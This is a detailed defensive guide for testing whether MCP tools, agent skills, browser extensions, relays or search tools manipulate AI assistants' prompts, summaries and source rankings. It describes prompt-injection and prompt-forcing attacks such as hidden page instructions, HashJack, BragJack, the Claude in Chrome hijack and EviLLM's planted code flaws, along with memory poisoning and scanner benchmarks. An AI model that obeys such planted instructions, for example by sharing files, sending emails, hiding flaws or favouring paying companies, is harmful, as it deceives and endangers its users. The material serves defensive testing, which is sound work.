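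Most fingerprint alarms have innocent causes, according to trackr.live. Makers reword their descriptions when they release a new version, and tools under development change constantly. The article recommends sending changes with a new version number to an ordinary approval queue and raising a security alert only when the version number is unchanged. This saves work, but a dishonest maker can also change the version number, so the client should withhold the tool in both cases.

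The article's sample search for mismatches is also narrower than the method it describes. It compares only the descriptions of tools that already have a stored hash, so it would miss a changed parameter list or a new tool. A firm should treat a tool without a stored hash as a change. It should also hash any other field that its client passes to the model or shows to the user, such as the display title. The same method works for skills if the firm hashes every file in the skill's folder.

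### What MCP requires and what clients record

The protocol leaves most of these precautions to whoever builds the client. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's list of tools to change over time. Servers that support change notices should send one when the list changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. A dishonest server can withhold the notice, so the client should compare fingerprints every time it receives the list. Clients must treat a tool's annotations (its maker's statements about how it behaves) as untrusted unless they trust the server. Showing users which tools the model can see is recommended but not required.

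Testers can check whether a server follows a recent rule about tool lists. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that these lists no longer vary between connections, and the specification also forbids a server to change its list as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. The Deadbugz server, which swapped its definitions after three calls, seems to break this rule. A tester can fetch the list on a new connection, make a dozen calls and fetch it again. Both fetches should use the same login, because the list may legitimately depend on the user's access rights. A server that changes its definitions on a set date would pass this test and still comply with the specification.

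The NSA found in May 2026 that the specification offered only basic guidance on logging, and that many implementations kept no logs or only minimal operational data. The July revision has since deprecated the protocol's own Logging feature and suggests general-purpose logging tools instead. The deprecation matters little for detecting manipulation, because the server wrote the feature's messages and a dishonest maker would control their content.

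A tester needs the client's own record of the text it passed to the model. trackr.live reports that Claude Desktop, Cursor and the Copilot agent in VS Code do not save the full list of tools where a company's monitoring system can read it. This report is a single blog post that refers to a 2025 version of the specification, so a tester should check the client in use. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that Google Cloud says its remote MCP servers include audit logging, and that GitHub says organisations can switch MCP access for Copilot users on or off. Neither statement shows that anyone keeps the wording of each tool description.

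The office worker's firm is better placed than most because it runs its own chat page and can save every list of tools it sends to the model, along with each tool call, result and answer. A firm that uses someone else's client can route traffic to remote servers through a gateway, which records the messages and passes them on. A gateway doesn't work for a server on an employee's laptop, because that server's messages to the client never cross the network.

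### How well automated scanners perform

Scanners are meant to automate much of this reading. Some check the files against fixed rules, while others use a language model to judge them. In *MalSkillBench*, the largest comparison, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested nine skill scanners in 12 configurations. Their 3,944 malicious skills included 703 from public repositories and 3,214 that they generated and then ran to confirm that the attacks worked. They also used 4,000 harmless skills to measure false alarms.

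Two smaller tests included Cisco's skill scanner. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) used 65 malicious and 13 harmless ones. Both papers propose their own detectors, so their authors had some incentive to find weaknesses in existing ones. For MCP servers, *When MCP Servers Attack* generated 120 malicious examples, ten for each of 12 types of attack, and ran two scanners on them.

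| Scanner | Tested by | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, rules and language model | Guo and colleagues | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco, rules and language model | Guo and colleagues | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent), language model | Guo and colleagues | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, rules only | Guo and colleagues | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Guo and colleagues | 28.7% | 2.1% |
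| VirusTotal | Guo and colleagues | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Cisco, default | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco, with language model | *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 85% | 67% |
| Cisco | *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 15% | 0 of 13 |
| mcp-scan (Invariant Labs), for MCP servers | *When MCP Servers Attack* | 3% | Not tested |

Cisco's detection rate ranges from 15% to almost 93%. Part of the difference comes from settings. *The Devil Wears Markdown*, for example, used a separate set of skills to decide how many alerts would count as a positive result. The choice of malicious skills matters at least as much. In the collection by Guo and colleagues, two accounts had published 81% of the skills from public repositories, and VirusTotal's detection rate differed by 66 percentage points depending on whether they counted only those skills or the full set. A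 scanner can score very well on such a sample by recognising one large campaign.

In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged 13 public collections into a set of 9,740 skills. They trained simple text classifiers on some of the collections and tested them on others. The best classifier caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from unfamiliar sources, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. Existing scanners with few false alarms found only a small fraction of the malicious skills.

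The language model a scanner uses also affects its results. In *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026), Skill-Scanner's detection rate ranged from 81.2% to 98.3% across five models. A useful scan report therefore names the model as well as the scanner's version.

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard did better than mcp-scan on MCP servers, but its detection rate varied by type of attack. It caught all ten servers with malicious startup code, four of the ten with poisoned tool metadata and two of the ten that returned manipulated results. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost around $0.50, and the researchers found the results unstable. They ran it with GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so a current version may do better. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's separate MCP server scanner on 1,907 sessions and concluded that it could not replace a detector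 trained for the task, though the researchers behind the paper had built such detectors themselves.

Developers' results for their own tools tend to be better and deserve more caution. *From Instructions to Exploits* reports that its detector found 95.2% of malicious skills on average, and that 80.2% of the skills it flagged were malicious. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports no false alarms and a miss rate of only 7.7% on 260 MCP servers, but it looks for accidental security flaws, so a search tool that puts paying customers first could pass its scan.

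Most of these tests concern theft and harmful code. The closest category to covert manipulation is what Guo and colleagues call content manipulation, in which skills put biased or false content into an assistant's output. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of these skills and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32.1%, far below their overall rates. Only Sentry's full scanner stayed above 91% in every category. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers kept a generated content manipulation skill only if another language model confirmed that the manipulation had worked, which excluded any slant too subtle for that model to notice.

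Only one of the 703 skills from public repositories fell into this category, so the researchers had almost no real examples to test with. *Context Matters* (2026), a study of skill marketplaces, treats scanner results as alerts instead of verdicts because nobody has reliable labels for the skills. A firm with hundreds of skills could reasonably use a scanner the same way, to decide which ones a person should read first. For the skill that compares payroll suppliers, someone still has to read the criteria and judge whether they are fair.

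## Checking summaries and displayed answers

A tester can't tell from an extension's code what its maker's server will leave out of a summary, so the tester also has to check the summaries. Suppose the office worker opens a payroll provider's contract as a web page. Under one clause, a customer who leaves within two years pays a penalty of three months' fees. She asks an assistant that can read the page for a summary, and the answer on her screen doesn't mention the penalty.

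The model may have left out the cancellation penalty. If her extension is responsible, it could have acted in any of three places. It could have added a request to the prompt to skip the cancellation terms. It could have removed the clause from the page before the assistant read it, so that the model accurately summarised an incomplete contract. Or it could have deleted the sentence about the penalty from the model's reply.

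Some of these changes leave traces in the stored conversation, the copy of the prompts and replies that the assistant's provider keeps on its servers and loads when the user reopens the chat. A firm that runs its own chat page keeps this copy itself.

| What the extension changes | Stored conversation | Contract page | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The altered prompt and an answer that follows it | Unchanged | No penalty in the answer; possibly her original question, if the extension hides its addition |
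| Page text | Her own prompt and an accurate answer about the altered text | Clause missing in her browser, present in a clean one | No penalty in the answer; possibly the full contract, if the extension removes the clause only while the assistant reads |
| Reply on the screen | Her own prompt and the full answer, including the penalty | Unchanged | No penalty in the answer |

The best first step is to compare the stored copy of an answer with the copy displayed on screen. If the stored answer mentions a penalty and the displayed one doesn't, something changed the text in between, and one case is enough to establish that. Asking the question again wouldn't establish it, because the model's answers vary.

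### Hidden rendering

Hidden rendering means presenting content so that the model and the person see different things, for example by hiding text from the person. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a web page, built by the firm Forever Security, that hid a command for the assistant behind a harmless-looking "Start setup" button. The coding assistant Cursor read the command and asked the developer to approve it, which took one keypress. The attack didn't work every time. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October, three weeks after the researchers reported it. An extension could hide text in the same way.

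Hidden rendering can also show the user text that the model never wrote. LayerX's *AiFrame* report describes a similar case, in which fake assistants covered the page with the operator's full-screen frame, which looked like the extension's own interface. A user who later signed in to the real Claude or ChatGPT would probably find no matching conversation there. False text can also appear around the answer. Forever Security's page could make the address bar in GitHub Copilot's built-in browser show GitHub's login address, though Copilot now has a fix.

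To find hidden text, the tester compares the text that the assistant received with a screenshot:

1. Save the text that the assistant received, from the client's log or the outgoing request. If neither contains it, save all the text in the DOM, including elements that the screen doesn't show.
2. Take a screenshot of the whole page at the same moment and extract its words with text-recognition software.
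3. List the sentences that appear in only one of the two.
4. Repeat the steps in a clean browser. If the mismatch remains, the website probably caused it. If it disappears, something in the user's browser is the likelier cause.

Many mismatches are harmless. Pages contain collapsed menus, and picture descriptions for blind users, that never appear in a screenshot.

The comparison also misses any change that affects the text and the screenshot equally. If the extension deletes the penalty clause from the page, both copies lack it, so they match. A reviewer can detect the deletion only by loading the page in a clean browser.

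Some assistants work from screenshots. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* reports that AI browsers such as Perplexity's Comet can pick up instructions that people can't see in a screenshot. Looking at the screenshot is therefore not enough to rule out hidden instructions, although raising its contrast may reveal faint text.

Instructions can also be hidden outside the page. SiliconANGLE's *New ‘HashJack’ technique lets attackers manipulate AI assistants* (2025) describes a method from the security firm Cato Networks that puts instructions after the "#" in a web address. Browsers don't send that part of the address to the website, so the site's logs won't contain it. The tester should save the complete address along with the page.

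A website can recognise an assistant that fetches pages from its provider's server. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Ayush Paul showed that a site could identify Claude from the label it sends with each request. The site could then give Claude a page with misleading instructions while people saw a normal one. Anthropic told him it had already found the issue, and eventually stopped the agent from following links on external pages. A clean browser would show the normal page, so the tester needs a record of what the provider's server fetched.

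### The stored conversation and the outgoing request

To check for a changed reply, the tester saves the text on the user's screen and compares it with the same conversation opened on a clean device. The tester must not sign in to the user's browser profile on the clean device, because browser sync can install the same extensions there. Reloading the chat on the original computer is not a reliable check, since the extension can make the same edit again. If the user has regenerated the answer, the tester should also confirm that both screens show the same version.

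The clean copy used to check a displayed answer has to come from the server, because a script that intercepts network data, as Urban VPN Proxy's did, could change a reply before the chat page's code receives it. The page's own data and the screen would then show the same altered reply, so comparing them would not reveal the change.

A match on the clean device doesn't rule out tampering by a relay. If a relay changed the answer before it reached the firm's chat page, the firm stored the altered version and every device will show it. Unless the provider signs its replies, the firm would have to ask the provider for the original answer to detect the change.

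To check whether a prompt was changed, the tester compares what the user typed with the request the browser sent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that an extension can replace the functions a page uses to send requests. Checking the text box is therefore not enough, because the request may contain an extra sentence that the box doesn't show.

The browser's developer tools list the requests the page sends, and a proxy (a program that passes traffic on and records it) also captures those from the extension's background script. The tester types a question with an unusual phrase, finds the request that contains the phrase, and reads everything around it. If the assistant reads pages through the browser, the same request may contain the contract text, which shows whether the penalty clause was still there. The request won't contain instructions that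 the provider adds on its server.

### What the browser demonstrations showed

Researchers have shown several times that an extension can access an assistant's prompts or its display. LayerX demonstrated this on ChatGPT and Gemini in 2025, and also tested Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek, according to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*. The Gemini demonstration used its side panel in Google Workspace, which can search a user's email and documents. LayerX found that an extension could send questions to the panel even when the user had closed it.

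In both demonstrations, the extension submitted its own questions. It didn't alter the user's questions or slant the answers, though its access to the text box would also let it change the user's prompt. LayerX told Google about the problem but doesn't mention a fix in its report. The ChatGPT demonstration also exposed a weakness in the clean-device check, because the extension deleted its chat afterwards and left nothing in the history to compare.

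The flaw publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-0628 affected Gemini Live, an assistant panel built into Chrome. Unit 42 found that an extension could run its own code inside the panel by using a permission that ad blockers rely on to change web traffic. The user only had to open the panel. The extension could then read local files, take screenshots, start the camera and display a phishing page where users expected Gemini. It could therefore put false text in a part of the browser that users have good reason to trust, but Unit 42 doesn't report altering a summary.

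Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026. The fix protects only the panel. Unit 42 explains that Chrome lets extensions change the Gemini website in an ordinary tab by design, so an answer in a tab could still have been altered even if the browser is fully updated.

A flaw in Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, let another extension change both the prompt and the page. Claude in Chrome accepted instructions from any code running on the claude.ai page without checking where the code came from. LayerX used another extension to place code there and send Claude its own prompts. When Claude asked for approval, the code repeatedly replied "Yes, proceed". The code also renamed a "Share" button "Request feedback" and told Claude to click it, so Claude shared a file while appearing to do something harmless. In other demonstrations, Claude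 sent emails and then deleted them.

Anthropic replied on 28 April 2026, a day after the report, that it already knew of the problem and would remove the faulty code. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, added approval steps instead. LayerX could still take control through a mode that lets Claude act without asking, and reports that an extension could start that mode without the user's consent. Anthropic did not respond to questions for CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension allowed 'any' other plugin to hijack*. In the same article, Ax Sharma of Manifold Security argues that monitoring prompts is not enough when an attacker can change what the assistant perceives. The renamed button supports his argument, since the prompt to click "Request feedback" would look harmless in a log.

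In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security presented BragJack, a set of attacks on five browser assistants. The fullest account is Хакер's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026). Weizman calls the method "prompt forcing" because the extension gives the assistant a complete prompt directly, without having to hide instructions in a page. The Chrome case is the same flaw as CVE-2026-0628.

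| Product | How the extension reached the assistant | Identifier and fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Changed the traffic of the page inside the panel | CVE-2026-0628, Chrome 143.0.7499.192 |
| Microsoft Edge | Sent a prompt as the assistant switched between its "Think" and "Do" modes | CVE-2026-55945, Edge 150.0.4078.48 |
| Perplexity Comet | Used a poorly protected test site that the assistant trusted | None given |
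| Opera Neon | Used a variant of the same method | None given |
| Claude in Chrome | Used a trusted marketing page that could pass prompts to the side panel | None given |

In the Comet demonstration, the assistant opened the test account's email, summarised it accurately and sent the summary to another address. The accounts of BragJack describe no slanting of summaries. Weizman knew of no real attacks, and the attack works only if the victim has already installed a malicious extension.

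Reports differ on which products have been fixed. Ankura (2026), a consultancy, states that the vendors have patched the flaws, whereas Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* confirms fixes only for Chrome and Edge. The vendors paid about $20,000 in rewards, including $7,000 for the Comet flaw, but a reward doesn't show that a flaw was fixed. Testers of Comet, Opera Neon or Claude in Chrome should ask the vendor which version contains the fix.

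### EviLLM

None of these demonstrations tested whether people would notice altered content. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested this for program code in *Beware EviLLM*, using two attacks they built to give ChatGPT users code with security flaws.

One attack uses a browser extension that lets the user's prompt go to ChatGPT unchanged and sends a copy to the attacker's server. There a small model, Llama 3.2, receives the prompt with an added instruction to introduce a flaw. The screen shows ChatGPT's genuine answer, but when the user presses the "copy code" button, the extension puts the flawed version on the clipboard. If either model returns several pieces of code in the same language, the extension can't match them and leaves the genuine code alone.

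An extension of this kind would pass the checks on the prompt and the displayed answer, because the request to ChatGPT contains only the user's words and the screen matches the stored conversation. To detect the change, the tester has to paste the copied text into an editor and compare it with the screen. A record of all the browser's traffic would also show the copy of the prompt going to an unfamiliar server. The extension could alter prose in the same way, for example by removing the penalty from a contract summary when the office worker copies it into an email to her manager.

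The other attack needs a stolen password instead of an extension. The attacker signs in to the victim's account and edits Custom Instructions, a ChatGPT setting that adds the same text to every prompt. Because ChatGPT adds the text on its own server, the outgoing request looks normal, and the account gives altered answers even on a clean device. To detect the edit, the tester has to read the account's settings or repeat the question from a new account. When the researchers checked in June 2025, ChatGPT sent no alert when someone changed the setting and did not display the setting during a normal chat.

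To find out what users would do, the researchers asked participants to write two Python programs with ChatGPT's help, one to save website comments in a database and retrieve the latest five, and another to encrypt and decrypt text. Participants had unlimited time and entered their final code in a web form. The researchers then looked for the planted flaws with a code scanner and by hand.

The 21 participants were unpaid volunteers, mostly graduate students with formal security training. In the extension experiment, 10 of 13 submitted code with both flaws, as did 7 of 8 in the account experiment. Only two people reported anything odd, and neither recognised an attack. One remarked that the ChatGPT site was not using an encrypted connection, but submitted flawed code. The other thought an earlier participant's text was still on the clipboard and submitted clean code.

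The paper describes participants who submitted both flaws as having missed them, but the study measured what people submitted, not what they noticed. Participants who avoided one or both flaws may not have detected anything. The study also had no group using an unaltered ChatGPT, so it can't show how many flaws would have appeared without the attacks.

The sample is very small, so a result of 10 in 13 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 95%. The researchers tried the extension on 22 other people and improved it before the main experiment. Participants who had previously thought about malicious output tended to submit fewer flaws, but this was one of several correlations and only just reached statistical significance.

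The experiments used GPT-4o, now an old model. The model's age matters more for the account attack, which depends on ChatGPT following a harmful instruction, than for the extension attack, which replaces the code after ChatGPT has answered. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI, but the paper doesn't say whether OpenAI responded.

The study shows that people with relevant training can miss a change even when the evidence is in front of them. A contract term left out of a summary may be even harder to notice, because someone who reads only the summary has nothing to compare it with.

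### Asking the assistant about tampering

Asking the assistant whether someone interfered with its answer may not be a reliable check. In the account attack, the planted instructions could include an order not to mention them. When ChatGPT still warned about a flaw, the researchers instructed it to call the flaw "banana overload", which made the warning meaningless to the user.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested whether models recognise text that someone else has placed in their replies. They used ten open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and 1,085 harmful requests. They forced each model to begin its reply with text it had not chosen, let it continue, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

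The main results cover the requests for which the planted text changed whether the model refused. On average, the models answered that they had meant the planted reply 25.3% of the time. Qwen3-14B distinguished planted from normal replies best, but it still answered that it had meant 12.7% of the planted replies and had not meant about 13% of its normal ones. The smallest models, with three or four billion parameters, barely distinguished the two or got them the wrong way round.

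The wording of the question made a large difference. When the researchers asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", three of the Qwen3 models denied it almost every time, whether or not anyone had, so their answers were no help in detecting tampering. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did better, denying tampering 24 and 27 percentage points less often, respectively, when it had happened than when it had not.

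The method is probably less reliable for checking summaries than it was in these tests. When models disowned a planted reply, they mostly explained that it broke their safety rules. After the researchers altered six models to suppress refusals, the difference between planted and normal replies almost disappeared. A contract summary that leaves out a penalty breaks no safety rule, so the model would lack its main clue. The study didn't test summaries like this or any of the large commercial assistants.

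A chat page that uses another company's model usually sends the earlier conversation back with each new question. If a relay between the page and the model has altered an answer, the model receives the altered version as its own earlier words. An extension that edits only the screen leaves the model with its original answer. If the extension hid a mention of a penalty, a tester could ask the model whether its answer mentioned one, and the model might correctly answer yes. But the extension can edit that reply too, so the tester would have to ask from a clean device, where they could simply read the original answer.

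### Finding the missing penalty

The tester first opens the stored conversation on a clean device. If the stored reply includes the penalty, something changed the reply before it appeared on the office worker's screen. If it doesn't, the tester checks the stored prompt for additions, then compares the text the assistant received with the contract as shown in a clean browser. If there is no relay and the prompt, page and account settings are all in order, the model most likely left the penalty out itself.

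This sequence isn't enough to show whether the office worker's summariser is manipulating answers. The summariser is meant to shorten them, so the screen will always differ from the stored conversation. The tester needs to find out whether it is more likely to drop damaging facts about the company that pays its maker than similar facts about other companies.

Testers can measure what a summary leaves out by checking it against a fixed list of facts. Before anyone generates the summary, a tester reads the contract and writes down each fact a buyer would need, such as "Leaving within two years costs three months' fees". Writing the list first prevents the tester from choosing only facts that turned out to be missing.

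The tester needs a scoring rule for each fact. For example, "Leaving early may cost extra" mentions a penalty but not its size, so the tester should decide beforehand whether that counts as including the fact. The tester should also count incorrect facts separately from missing ones, because changing three months to one is a different manipulation from leaving the number out. The scorer shouldn't know which summaries came from the extension. A second person can score some of the summaries independently to check whether the rules are clear enough.

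The tester then makes two copies of the contract, one naming the company that pays the summariser's maker and the other naming a rival. The copies are otherwise identical. In this invented example, the list has 20 facts and the tester collects 20 summaries under each condition. Each figure is the number of times a fact appeared correctly.

| Fact | Assistant alone, paying company | With summariser, rival | With summariser, paying company |
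|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Two-year term | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Notice needed to stop renewal | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| Penalty for leaving early | 19 | 16 | 3 |
| Support hours | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Other 15 facts, out of 300 | 237 | 181 | 187 |
| All facts, out of 400 | 320 (80%) | 250 (63%) | 245 (61%) |

On its own, the assistant left out the penalty once, so one missing penalty proves little. The summariser covers fewer facts for both companies, as expected of a tool that shortens text. However, it mentions the penalty 16 times for the rival and only three times for the paying company, although the contracts differ only in the company's name. A tester who compared only the total number of facts covered would miss this, because the totals are almost the same for both companies. The tester should choose the penalty as the main comparison in advance, because with 20 facts some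 differences will appear by chance.

A summariser could identify the company by its web address instead of its name, and would then treat both test copies alike. It is also worth scoring summaries of the two companies' real contract pages for this reason, using a separate list for each contract. Those results are harder to interpret because the contracts differ.

Fact-list scoring also misses changes of emphasis. A summary can include every fact but mention a penalty only in its last line or call it "modest". The tester can record where each fact appears, but someone has to judge the tone.

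## Checking the ranking of sources

An assistant's answer about payroll providers often comes with links to its sources. If one company's pages keep appearing at the top, a tester may suspect tool B, which found the pages, or the extension, which can edit the screen. Before checking either, the tester has to decide which list of sources to look at, because a single answer involves four:

- the returned list, which is what tool B's search sent back, say ten pages in order
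- the input list, which is what the model received after the client shortened the results or merged several searches
- the cited list, which is the pages that the model's answer links to
- the displayed list, which is what the office worker sees on her screen

These lists differ even when nobody interferes. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet to GPT-5.4 nano, a small model they used to represent ChatGPT. For each question, its search returned 26 pages on average and the model cited three. The displayed list can also be longer than the cited one. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that answers listed 10.5 sources on average but cited about 6.9 of them in the text. A tester should therefore always compare the same type of list, such as the cited list, with and without the component.

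| List | How a component could change it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | Tool B puts paying customers first, leaves out a rival or adds a page | The firm's log shows only the altered list, so the tester needs an outside comparison |
| Input | A relay changes the results on their way to the model; an extension edits a results page that the assistant reads through the browser | The model provider's record of the request, for a relay; the same page in a clean browser, for an extension |
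| Cited | A relay changes links in the reply; text from tool B or an addition to the prompt tells the model which site to cite | The provider's copy of the reply; the saved prompt and tool result |
| Displayed | An extension moves, removes or inserts links | The stored answer, opened on a clean device |

A firm that uses the provider's own search instead of tool B can check only what the provider reveals. Chen and Koudas found that OpenAI's API returns the search queries and a ranked list of the pages found. Gemini's API returns the queries and the sources used, but no ranking.

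Their results also suggest a quick check for links that the search never returned. All 22,315 links that the GPT model cited were on the list its search returned, so if an answer from that model contains any other link, a relay or an extension may have added it. With other models, the link could also be one that the model remembered or made up.

### How order affects the model

Models often favour text that comes early. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) proposes two causes. One is how a model's architecture represents the position of each word. The other is training data in which relevant passages are unevenly spread across positions, which teaches the model to favour early text.

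Estimates of how much a source's position affects whether a model cites it range from no effect to an overwhelming one. The effect is largest when the sources are otherwise similar. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave six models pairs of closely matched product reviews and recorded which review each model cited first. The models almost always cited the top one first. But about 86% of the answers in the wider experiment linked to only one page, so the models usually had to pick one of two very similar texts.

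Longer lists give smaller effects. In *C-SEO Bench* (2025), Puerto, Gubri and colleagues gave models ten product descriptions and moved a randomly chosen one to the top. On average, GPT-4o-mini then cited it 2.77 places earlier, compared with 1.78 places earlier when it was moved to second place. Claude 3.5 Haiku cited the description moved to the top 1.61 places earlier. Both are small models from 2024.

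Chen and Koudas tested newer models by showing them eight real sources in eight different orders. The GPT model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited it in 57–59% of answers wherever it appeared.

Figures from ordinary use can exaggerate the effect of rank on citation, because search engines try to put the best pages first. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) separated the effect of rank from that of page quality. When GPT-5.4 ran its own searches, it cited 85% of the pages in first place but only 43% of those in fifth. They then took the saved conversations, swapped two pages that supported the same fact, and had the model regenerate only the final answer. A page was 7.9 percentage points more likely to be cited when it was the higher of the two, but this result was not statistically significant after correction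 for multiple tests. In another 56 pairs, the average effect was zero, give or take about five points.

The answers in that study typically contained 29 citations to six different pages. This may explain the small effect, because a page that supports the answer has many chances to be cited whatever its position. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey from July, names position and relevance as the two most robust influences on citation. The later experiments suggest that this is too strong as a general rule, so a firm has to measure the effect of position on its own assistant.

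Leaving a page out of the results prevents a citation more reliably than moving it down. If tool B drops the cheapest payroll provider's page, the model can't cite it from tool B's results, though it might still name the provider from memory. In Chen and Koudas's data, 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands the user hadn't named had no support from any cited page.

### Steering through the text of a source

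Website owners can't choose their place on the list, so they try to write pages that models will prefer, a practice called generative engine optimization. The early experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the idea, added quotations, statistics and citations to pages. According to *SCI-Defense* (2026), this raised the pages' visibility in generated answers by up to about 40%.

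Others used openly hostile methods. Kumar and Lakkaraju computed strings of text that made a model recommend a particular product, and Pfrommer and colleagues used planted instructions to change the order of sources. Nestaas and colleagues showed that such instructions could affect Bing Copilot and Perplexity, and could lower a competitor's ranking. Puerto and colleagues point out that much of this work used very small samples. Kumar and Lakkaraju, for example, used ten fictitious coffee machines.

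Later tests found honest rewriting much less effective. Puerto and colleagues tried it in six subject areas and found significant gains in only three of 54 cases, and none with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best rewrite moved a retail product up by 0.36 places, while putting the product at the top of the input list moved it up by 2.77. Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference from Aggarwal's result to the measure, since Aggarwal and colleagues mainly counted how many words an answer devoted to a page, not how early it cited the page.

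*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods on 729 items. The computed strings did worst when the attacker didn't know the ranking system's exact prompt. The six strongest rewrites gained roughly one place in a list of ten. The most effective method queried the ranking system repeatedly and kept whatever text worked. These tests also used small, older models, so they are weak evidence about current large assistants. However, *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which AI search engines filtered out traditional search spam but remained vulnerable to text aimed at the model.

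Tool B can put a page first, so the modest results for rewriting don't carry over to it. Unlike website owners, it doesn't have to get the page into the search results, and it doesn't lose its advantage when rivals copy the trick. The position experiments apply to it directly because they changed a page's position, which tool B controls.

Tool B also controls the text it returns for each page. Selvam and Ghosh gave the model the same facts about a page either as plain paragraphs or with headings and lists. The structured version received about half a citation more per answer, though it wasn't clearly more likely to be cited at all. They changed only the text that reached the model, not the website. A search tool could likewise add headings and lists to the text of a paying customer's page and leave the others as they were. The firm should therefore log the full text of each result as well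 as the links and their order.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Some companies have tried to influence future answers through the assistant's memory, where it keeps facts and preferences between conversations. Microsoft (2026) calls this AI recommendation poisoning. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company weeks later in an unrelated conversation.

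Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were real businesses, and free tools for making the buttons were available online. These figures count attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many assistants stored the instruction or how many recommendations changed. It says that success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

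The button belongs to a website, but an extension that can edit prompts could add the same sentence once. The stored memory could then slant answers even without the extension, like the altered Custom Instructions in the EviLLM study. Before comparing answers, the tester should read the saved memories, make a copy, and delete any that nobody recognises. The tester can also search the firm's email and web logs for links that open an assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

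### Two measures of a changed order

Suppose tool B returns the same ten pages on two occasions, but one page has moved from eighth place to second. Kendall's tau measures the change by counting pairs. Ten pages make 45 pairs. The page has overtaken the six that were in places two to seven, so six pairs have flipped and 39 have not:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs = (39 − 6) ÷ 45 = 0.73

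A tau of 1 means the order is identical, and −1 means it is reversed. Every pair counts equally, so a change at the top affects tau as much as the same change near the bottom. Tau also requires both lists to contain the same items, as *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) notes, so it can't handle a page that tool B has dropped.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids both problems. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

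RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + …)

Here A₁ is the share of the top one item that the two lists have in common, A₂ is the share of the top two, and so on. The result runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The tester chooses p, a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller p gives more weight to the top of the lists. In the payroll example, A₁ is 1 because the first page hasn't changed. A₂ is 1/2, A₃ is 2/3, and the shares keep rising until they reach 1 again at A₈. With p set to 0.7, RBO is 0.79.

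The table compares this with two other moves of six places.

| Move | Pairs flipped | Kendall's tau | RBO (p = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh to first | 6 of 45 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Eighth to second | 6 of 45 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Tenth to fourth | 6 of 45 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

RBO is more sensitive to changes at the top because its formula gives the most weight to the shortest lists, and because one different page is a larger share of a top two than of a top nine. RBO and tau have different scales, so an RBO of 0.79 doesn't necessarily mean a smaller change than a tau of 0.73.

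The tester should fix p before seeing the results, because the score depends on it. With p at 0.9, the payroll move scores 0.88. The score also depends on the software. The formula in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) stops at the end of the list and uses a p of 0.8, so two identical lists of ten would score only 0.89.

Neither measure shows which company benefited. The score is the same whether the paying company or a rival rises six places, so the tester also has to record the paying company's position in every run.

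### Movement without interference

Source lists also change for innocent reasons. Search services add new pages, and results can depend on the user's location or account. The model generates its words, including its search terms, partly at random.

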